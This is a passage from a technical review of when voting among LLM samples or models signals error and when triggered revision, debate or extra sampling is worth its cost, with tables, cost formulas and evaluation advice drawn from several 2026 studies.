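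They used this finding to build a better detector. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a small classifier uses the second model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The system combines this estimate with one from the first model's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Larger second models helped more. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The method requires access to both models' activations and labelled answers to train the classifiers.

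Other methods need less access:

- Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use only the models' text. They compare how similar one model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers. In tests of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely where each model's own samples agreed.
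- Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model process the answer once without writing anything. This predicted correctness better than signals from the first model alone on MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K. Having the second model write its own answer worked better still, but took 10 to 100 times as much computation.

### A cascade from two models to four

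*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) replaces repeated samples with single answers from different models. Two models answer each question, and the system accepts their answer if they agree. Otherwise, it asks two more models and takes a vote among all four.

| Problem set | Two models | Four models on every question | Cascade | Questions sent to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.1% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 3% |
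| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 11% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 60% |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 70% |

The cascade matched the four-model vote at a lower cost, but the match was almost guaranteed. If two of the four models agree, no other answer can get more than two votes, so the other two models can at most produce a tie. For the same reason, the cascade cannot correct an error that the first two models share.

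On AIME 2024, a vote over 32 samples from one of the models, Qwen3-235B, scored only 43.3%, compared with 70% for the four-model panel. Some of this gap comes from the strength of the other models, since removing Qwen3-235B raised the panel's accuracy to 77%. The set also has only 30 problems.

Liu derives a formula for how often all the models in a panel agree on the same wrong answer. For two models, it simplifies to

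*s*² × [(1 − *a*)² + *ρ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)].

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. *s* is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer.

With *a* = 70% and *s* = 50%, two models with unrelated errors would share a wrong answer on about 2.3% of questions. At *ρ* = 0.47, the average Liu measured between models from different developers, the figure rises to 4.7%. Repeated samples from one model had a higher average correlation, 0.68, so using a different model reduces shared errors but leaves many of them.

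When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but 77% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure comes from 26 unanimous answers, six of which the grader marked wrong. Liu found that two of the six were correct answers in a different format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. For one of these, all four models gave an enthalpy as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gives 11.44 kJ per gram.

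The grader may have rejected other correct answers. The panel scored only 36.9% on GPQA Diamond, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 63% right in Ding's test of 48 questions from the same set. The panel's score may also be lower because Liu made the questions harder, for example by leaving out the answer options. But if the grading was too strict, unanimous answers were right more often than reported.

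### When different models make the same error

Other studies found many more shared errors than Tan and colleagues did. Ding looked at the questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 (67%), compared with the 31% expected from how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance.

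*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote over 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These figures can't be directly compared with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, which counts all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model got right. If GPT-4.1 got about half of Ding's questions wrong, as in the main test, each Claude model repeated roughly 25% to 40% of GPT-4.1's errors. Multiple-choice questions also offer few ways to be wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues used free-text answers.

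*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that two models' errors match more often when the models share a developer or are both accurate. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two companies had announced no connection between the models. A builder should measure how often two models make the same mistakes on the questions they will be used for before relying on their agreement.

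*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as strong evidence that it needs checking. During its tests, the researchers tried a second model to save money. It disagreed with the first on one item, which revealed a wrong translation that they had already accepted.

### What a second model adds to the trigger

If a system already revises the answers on which the samples disagree, it needs to ask the second model only about the unanimous ones. In the worked example, revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Suppose the second model disagrees with 20% of the 450 right unanimous answers and repeats 20% of the 50 errors. The system then revises the answers in dispute, 90 right and 40 wrong, spoiling 9 and repairing 12, for a net gain of 3. If the second model instead repeats 60% of the errors,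 the system revises only 20 wrong answers and repairs 6, but still spoils 9, for a net loss of 3.

Both results are better than the loss of 30 from revising every unanimous answer, but even the gain of three takes 500 extra model calls. The check is more useful when the second model rarely disputes right answers or when a missed error has serious consequences.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, improve on simple disagreement by allowing for the second model's own uncertainty. Their system passes a question to a stronger model when this score is high enough:

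(chance that the stronger model gives a different answer) − (chance that two of the stronger model's answers differ).

Suppose every path from the weaker model gives Jacqueline Kennedy as the spouse of the president born on 4 August 1961. If 90% of the stronger model's answers are Michelle Obama and 10% are Kennedy, the first term is 0.9. Two of the stronger model's answers differ 18% of the time, so the second term is 0.18 and the score is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. If the stronger model's answers are instead spread evenly over five names, including Kennedy, both terms are 0.8 and the score is 0. Most of the stronger model's answers differ from the weaker model's in both cases, but they mostly agree with each other only in the first.

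Noorani and colleagues train small predictors on earlier answers from both models, without any answer key, so the system can compute the score for a new question without running the stronger model. On tasks that involve writing database queries or code, their method was more accurate than routing based on the weaker model's self-consistency over eight samples when both methods passed on the same share of questions. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, where answers are easy to group. If both models tend to make the same error, the score stays low and the system still accepts the wrong answer.

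### Reordering the options

For multiple-choice questions, a system can shuffle the options separately for each sample and count votes by content instead of by letter, which takes no extra samples. If a model always chose the third of four options, its samples would all agree when the order stayed the same. With shuffling, five samples would all agree only 0.4% of the time, the same rate as random guesses.

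Ding's results suggest that shuffling the answer options would split some unanimous votes, especially for GPT-4.1-mini, but the study did not test shuffling as a trigger for revision. Shuffling would also lower agreement on some right answers, so the builder would have to reset the agreement threshold. It would not help when the model chooses the same wrong answer wherever it appears among the options.

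### Checking a random share of accepted answers

A builder can also have a person check a random subset of the unanimous answers, or compare them with a trusted source. This finds errors that every model shares, provided the source is right. It corrects only the checked answers, so checking 10% of the 500 unanimous answers in the worked example would find about five of the 50 errors.

Checking a subset of unanimous answers is mainly useful for estimating how often such answers are wrong. The error rate varies too much to assume a value, from 0.5% for Liu's panel on MATH-500 to 48% for GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA Diamond. If a check of 100 unanimous answers finds 10 errors, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%. If it finds none, the true rate is probably below 3%.

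Liu's results give a rough idea of how many labelled questions a builder needs. The 90% interval for a panel's predicted accuracy was about ±1.4 percentage points with 500 questions and about ±5 points with 198. These intervals are for accuracy on all of a panel's answers, not just the unanimous ones. If half the answers are unanimous, a builder who samples from all questions has to label twice as many to get the same number of unanimous answers, so it is more efficient to sample only from the unanimous ones.

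The checks should continue after the system is in use, because facts change and users may start asking about new topics. Recording results separately for each topic also helps, because a low average error rate could hide a topic on which the model is consistently wrong. On such a topic, the system could look up the facts every time, even when the samples agree.

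## Testing whether the trigger is worth its cost

A trigger can beat plain voting and still waste computation. The same revisions might help just as much on randomly chosen questions, or using the same amount of computation for extra samples might help more. To find out, an evaluator has to test these alternatives on the same set of questions.

### The alternatives to compare

For a set of questions with known answers, the evaluator should compare five policies:

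- accept every plurality answer
- revise every plurality answer
- revise the answers that the trigger selects
- revise a random set of the same size
- spend the computation that revision would use on more samples, then vote

The first two are both needed because some learned gates in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* beat one and lost to the other.

The first four need no extra model calls once the system has revised every plurality answer. The random policy doesn't need a random draw, because if revising every answer changes the number of right answers by *G*, revising a random share *f* changes it by *f* × *G* on average.

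The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 questions, using a trigger that revises answers with fewer than four of five votes.

| Policy | Answers revised | Repairs | Harmful edits | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 260 | 740 |
| Revise everything | 1,000 | 78 | 74 | 0 | 744 |
| Revise a random 30% | 300 | 23 | 22 | 182 | 741 |
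| Revise what the trigger selects | 300 | 48 | 14 | 100 | 774 |

Revising the questions the trigger selects gains 34 right answers, and revising the random set gains about one, so almost all of the benefit comes from the choice of questions. If the random set had gained 30, most of the benefit would have come from the revision method, and the trigger would have added little.

The evaluator should also score a single ordinary answer, because voting can lower accuracy. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested Ministral 3 8B on 150 GSM8K problems. A single answer at temperature 0 scored 90.7%, a debate scored 79.3%, and a vote over three paths scored 74.7%. Compared only with the vote, the debate appears to gain almost five points. Some of the sampled paths contained garbled arithmetic or no readable answer, and Hu and colleagues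 suspect that a temperature of 0.7 was too high for this model on arithmetic.

### A random trigger as a control

Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, used a random control in a different setting. Five copies of a model discussed a false claim, and the system gave them a correction after four turns. Whenever their messages became too similar, the system prompted each copy to find a flaw in the consensus. This trigger fires on too much agreement instead of too little, so the experiment is only an analogy for a consistency trigger.

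With GPT-4o-mini, the group came to reject the false claim in 43.9% of 310 discussions without the instruction, 57.4% when it came at random turns, and 61.6% when the trigger chose the turn. Giving the instruction at random turns achieved 13.5 points of the trigger's 17.7-point gain. The other 4.2 points could be due to chance, since 53 discussions succeeded only with the trigger and 40 only with random timing (*p* = 0.21). The trigger also gave the instruction slightly more often, 1.19 times per discussion compared with 1.02. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction didn't help with either timing.

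### The same computation spent on more samples

Revision makes a model write more, and writing more can raise accuracy whatever the extra text contains. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested for this effect with three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Most of the methods tested had the model plan, criticise, rewrite or debate its answers. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token the model generated and compared the result with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

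This took only one pool of 16 paths per question. To estimate the accuracy of a vote over six paths, for example, Mirzaei repeatedly picked six from the pool at random and counted their votes. Doing this for several numbers of paths gives a curve of accuracy against compute, so each method can be compared with voting at the same amount of compute.

Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than the vote, and ten were reliably worse. On GSM8K with the smallest model, for example, a debate scored 74.0%, slightly higher than a single chain of thought (72.0%) but lower than a vote with the same number of tokens (79.2%).

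These methods used only what the model already knew, and most of them ran on every question. Their results therefore give more reason for caution about unaided revision than about triggers or retrieval.

Two other studies support including this comparison. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined failures in multi-agent systems and found that reflecting on the failure or consulting a critic did no better than rerunning the whole task when each method was allowed three attempts. Intervening only at the single step that looked suspicious did better than rerunning in all 15 comparisons. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reported that Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7% on a hard version of GSM8K with a single answer, 48.3% when copies of the model each revised their own work alone, and 20.7% when the copies debated.

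In the strictest version of this test for a consistency trigger, extra samples are drawn only for the questions the trigger selects. If each revision takes as much computation as sampling five paths, the system instead draws five more paths for each selected question and votes over all ten. If this does as well as revision, the benefit comes from extra computation on hard questions, not from revising the reasoning.

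### Reporting the results

The evaluator should report repairs, harmful edits and missed errors separately, since the first two determine how certain the net gain is. *REWIND* (2026) tests a method that rewrites the uncertain parts of a reasoning path. On 500 math problems, an average run solved 46 that a standard sampling method got wrong and failed on 21 that the standard method got right, a net gain of 25 problems, or 5 percentage points.

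If one policy wins on *b* questions and the other on *c*, out of *N*, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*N* and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

For *REWIND* the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1.8 to 8.2 points. If the method had won on 146 problems and lost on 121, the net gain would still be 25 problems, but the interval would run from −1.4 to 11.4 points.

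A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. The evaluator draws *N* questions from the test set with replacement, recomputes the difference between the policies, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Such an interval accounts for variation in which questions are chosen, but not for variation in the model's sampled answers. With five paths per question, a second run can send different questions to revision, so the evaluator should also repeat the whole test with fresh samples.

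Testing many thresholds or revision methods makes it likely that one will look good by chance. When Mirzaei corrected for this within each combination of model and dataset, ten differences remained significant. Only two remained after a correction across all 36 comparisons.

The damage rate also depends on which answers it covers. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system for financial questions that diagnoses each draft answer and repairs it if the expected gain is high enough. They scored each fact that a complete answer must contain. Over all drafts, the system recovered 14.6% of the missing facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. On the drafts it sent to repair, the figures were 20.3% and 5.3%. Users experience the 2.1% damage rate, but a builder setting a threshold needs the 5.3% rate.

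Guo and colleagues also counted the tokens used for diagnosis on every question, including those the system left alone. Although the system repaired only 54% of drafts, it used 56% more tokens than checking and revising every draft once. Tests of a consistency trigger should likewise count the tokens used for all sampled paths.

### Three votes, then a debate

Hu and colleagues tested a trigger similar to the one in Verify-and-Edit, but it started a debate instead of retrieval. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining two to four facts from passages in the prompt. Each model answered each question three times at temperature 0.7, and a debate started only if all three answers differed.

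In the debate, two copies of the model each wrote an initial answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a seventh call gave the verdict. The debate also ran on all the other questions, so we can see what effect it would have had at each level of agreement. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Model and votes | Questions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Net change |
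|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3-0 | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) | −1 |
| Llama, 2-1 | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) | −3 |
| Llama, 1-1-1 | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | +14 |
| Ministral, 3-0 | 98 | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) | −3 |
| Ministral, 2-1 | 109 | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) | −8 |
| Ministral, 1-1-1 | 93 | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | +5 |

For both models, debate helped overall only when all three answers differed. Debating a random set of questions of the same size would have gained about 2.5 questions with Llama and lost about two with Ministral, so using the trigger was much better than selecting questions at random.

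Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement predicts where debate is safe, but not where it is needed. With Llama, debate changed a right answer to a wrong one on 14% of the unanimous questions, 17% of those with a 2-1 vote, and only 2.7% (2 of 74) of those with three different answers. But these are shares of all questions in each group, and only 12 of the 74 voted answers were right before debate, so few could be made wrong. As a share of right answers, the rate for questions with three different answers fell much less with Llama, and with Ministral it rose to half.

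The trigger therefore worked mainly because most of the answers it selected were wrong. Debate repaired about the same share of wrong answers at every level of agreement, and there is no good evidence that it damaged a smaller share of right answers when the samples disagreed. Ministral's results also support the earlier warning about overall damage rates. Its overall rate was about 22%, less than half the rate on the answers that the trigger sent to debate.

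The overall scores were:

| Policy | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over three answers | 40.3% | 49.0% |
| Debate on every question | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Debate when all three answers differ | 45.0% | 50.7% |

The trigger beat the better of the other two policies by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral. The 95% intervals run from −3.7 to 5.3 and from −1.7 to 4.0, so either gain could be due to chance. The combined gain across the two models is 1.6 points, which is still not significant.

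With Llama, the trigger answered 14 more questions correctly than plain voting, with 16 repairs and two harmful edits. By the formula above, the interval for the gain runs from about 1.9 to 7.4 points, which is good evidence that the trigger improved on the vote. Its advantage over debating every question remains uncertain, because the two policies differ in outcome on 66 questions, with the trigger correct on 35 and debate correct on 31. If that pattern continued, it would take nearly 5,000 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

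The abstract mistakenly says the vote was unanimous but wrong on 66% of the questions that debate helped. With Llama, debate helped on 47 questions, and the vote was unanimous on 17 of them (36%). The 66% (31 of 47) also includes 2-1 votes, as the paper correctly states later. The distinction matters for recovering the useful debates that the trigger missed, because no threshold can single out the 17 with unanimous votes, while a stricter one would catch the 14 with 2-1 votes but also spoil 17 right answers.

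Hu and colleagues gave both methods the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question, but they used very different amounts. With Llama, the three votes together used a median of 26 tokens, compared with 518 for the debate, so most of the voted answers must have included little or no written reasoning. Part of the debate's benefit may have come from writing out any reasoning at all, and a vote over three full chains of thought might have done as well. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

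### Choosing between a small vote and a large one

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* also tests agreement as a trigger, but the system draws more samples when answers disagree. The results therefore concern how to allocate samples, not whether revision helps. The test used all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with at least 64 samples per question.

Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, where the model tended towards a wrong answer. The average still rose because the chance rose sharply on a few questions, by up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

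The gate draws eight samples and accepts the most common answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it takes a vote over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always voting over 64, while using 63% and 71% as many samples. None of the 22 combinations of initial sample size and threshold did meaningfully better than the 64-sample vote.

The gate had little chance of beating the large vote, because it can do so only where the small vote is right and the large one is wrong. When six of eight samples agree, the large vote will usually return the same answer. An answer that the model gives 40% of the time gets six or more of eight votes only about 5% of the time. The gate's realistic benefit is to save samples, but the study doesn't compare it with a fixed-size vote that uses the same average number of samples. Interpolating between the study's results for 32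 and 64 samples suggests that the gate was about 0.4 points better than such a vote, which is too little to matter.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses a stronger design for this kind of test. It compares its method of allocating samples with random and uniform allocation at the same total budget, and it tunes the adaptive-consistency threshold so that the average number of samples matches that budget.

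The GPQA results that matter most for a revision trigger are the accuracies at each level of agreement:

| Share of samples giving the plurality answer | Qwen: questions, accuracy | Llama: questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56, 33.9% | 79, 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83, 27.7% | 84, 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 59, 52.5% | 35, 28.6% |

For Llama, agreement had no useful relation to accuracy, so a trigger based on it would do about as well as selecting answers at random. In that case, a builder should revise every answer or none. For Qwen, high-agreement answers were more accurate, but nearly half of them were still wrong. By the break-even condition, revising them would raise accuracy overall if the repair rate exceeded about 1.1 times the damage rate.

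The study does not explain why agreement failed. Lucky guesses may partly explain the failure for Llama, whose scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but they cannot explain why Qwen's sampled answers agreed so strongly on so many wrong answers.

Choosing the best sample size for each question would reach 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, which suggests that a better gate could gain a lot. Part of that gain is luck, because the calculation uses the same samples to choose the size and to score the result. When votes used at most 32 samples, choosing the size on one half of the samples and scoring on the other lowered the figure from 46.1% to 43.9% for Qwen and from 40.7% to 38.1% for Llama. The same caution applies to the 56% and 58% that Hu and colleagues calculate for a perfect choice between voting and debate.

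### Why token probabilities did no better

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* also tests two signals based on token probabilities. The first is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the whole path. A gate using this average scored within about 0.1 points of the large vote on the 151 questions tested, even with its threshold tuned on those questions.

Mean entropy over a path mostly measures how predictable the prose is, because only one of about 602 tokens is the answer. The mean was 0.2232 over the whole path and 0.2237 without the answer token, so that token has almost no effect on the average, even though its own mean entropy was much lower, at 0.0536.

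The second signal avoids this problem by using only the answer token, comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely letter. By that point, the chosen letter almost always has nearly all the probability. Even in samples that disagreed with the plurality, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer before the model writes the letter.

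Across all questions, the odds exceeded 22,000 to one in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, a small but significant difference. Right and wrong samples for the same question showed no detectable difference. The study gives more weight to the second comparison because voting selects among answers to one question. The first comparison is more relevant to a revision trigger, which is used to select among questions. The signal may therefore be of some use, but the gap is small and the study did not build a trigger to test it.

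### When the trigger saves computation

A trigger reduces the number of revisions but adds the cost of sampling. Let *n* be the number of sampled paths, *f* the share of questions that go to revision, and *R* the cost of one revision, measured in single answers. The average cost per question is *n* + *fR*. The simplest alternative is to draw one answer and always revise it, which costs 1 + *R*. The trigger is cheaper if

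*n* + *fR* < 1 + *R*,

which rearranges to

*R* > (*n* − 1)/(1 − *f*).

With five paths and a trigger rate of 40%, as in Verify-and-Edit, the trigger is worth using only if a revision takes more than 4/0.6, or about 6.7, times as much compute as a single answer. The table gives this minimum for other settings.

| Sampled paths | 10% revised | 40% revised | 70% revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
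| 5 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 21.1 | 31.7 | 63.3 |

Verify-and-Edit may not meet the condition. For a rationale of two sentences, a revision takes five model calls: two to write the verifying questions, two to answer them and one for the final answer. If each call takes as much compute as a sampled path, sampling five paths and revising 40% of answers averages 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7 calls per question, while generating one path and revising every answer takes 1 + 5 = 6. The trigger still saves searches, which could matter more if they are slow or expensive. It may also improve accuracy, since Zhao and colleagues found that revising too many answers did harm.

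Stopping early makes the condition easier to meet. If the system needs only four paths on average, the minimum falls from 6.7 to 5.

The calculation changes if the system would draw the samples anyway, for example because voting improves accuracy enough to justify them. Revising every plurality answer then takes *n* + *R* in compute, so the trigger saves compute whenever it leaves any question unrevised. The remaining question is whether the revisions justify the additional *fR*. In the worked example, if a revision takes as much compute as five single answers, 300 revisions take as much as 1,500 single answers and gain 34 right answers, or about 44 single answers' worth of compute for each right answer gained.

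If revision starts afresh, as the debate in the MuSiQue test did, always revising needs no first answer and takes only *R* calls. The trigger then saves calls if *R* > *n*/(1 − *f*). With three votes and a trigger rate of 25%, *R* must exceed four, and the debate took seven calls. Using the trigger averages 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4.75 calls, about a third fewer than debating every question. Hu and colleagues assume 3.6 calls in their estimate, which overstates the saving as about half.

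The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost. Debate and critique require the model to reread earlier text, and in the MuSiQue test the passages made up most of the cost because every call included about 2,000 tokens of passage text. The options may rank differently by time, since a system can draw all its samples in parallel but has to run most revision steps one after another. A builder should therefore use measured prices or waiting times in the formula.

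### Signs of a badly set trigger

The easiest problem to spot is a trigger that fires almost never or almost always. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, which has the model retry only if it labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled every answer right, so it never retried, and Reflexion became ordinary chain of thought. It still scored well relative to the tokens it used, because it used so few. The 3-billion-parameter model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. Accuracy and token use alone would not reveal this difference, so an evaluator should always report the trigger rate.

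Hu and colleagues found the opposite failure when they looked for a way to catch unanimous errors. They asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong, then to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all 127 unanimous answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have pushed it to change them, but the check did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

A trigger can also add model calls because its score contains no information. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate until a judge's consensus scores gave enough evidence to stop. On GSM8K, this rule averaged about four calls and reached 97.0% accuracy, while five fixed rounds took 15 calls and reached 99.0%. On MMLU, it ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions, using 2.1 times as many calls as five fixed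 rounds with no gain in accuracy.

The cause was visible during calibration, before the main test. On the 40 MMLU calibration questions, the average consensus score was 0.93 when the final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. A builder can make the same check by comparing accuracy at each vote count before running any revisions. A single vote among the three models also matched five rounds of debate on both sets, so there was little reason to debate these questions.

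Even if agreement predicts accuracy, the threshold may be too high or too low. The clearest evidence comes from the vote counts on either side of it (see the threshold table in the earlier section). In the MuSiQue test, also sending 2-1 votes to debate would have lowered Llama's score from 45.0% to 44.0% and Ministral's from 50.7% to 48.0%, below the score for plain voting.

With Llama, 165 answers were still wrong after the triggered debates, and moving the threshold could help with only 56 of them, which had 2-1 votes. Another 61 had unanimous votes and need a check from outside the samples. The other 48 had already been through a debate and need a better revision method. A rise in the collision index after a change of model is an early warning that unanimous errors may increase.
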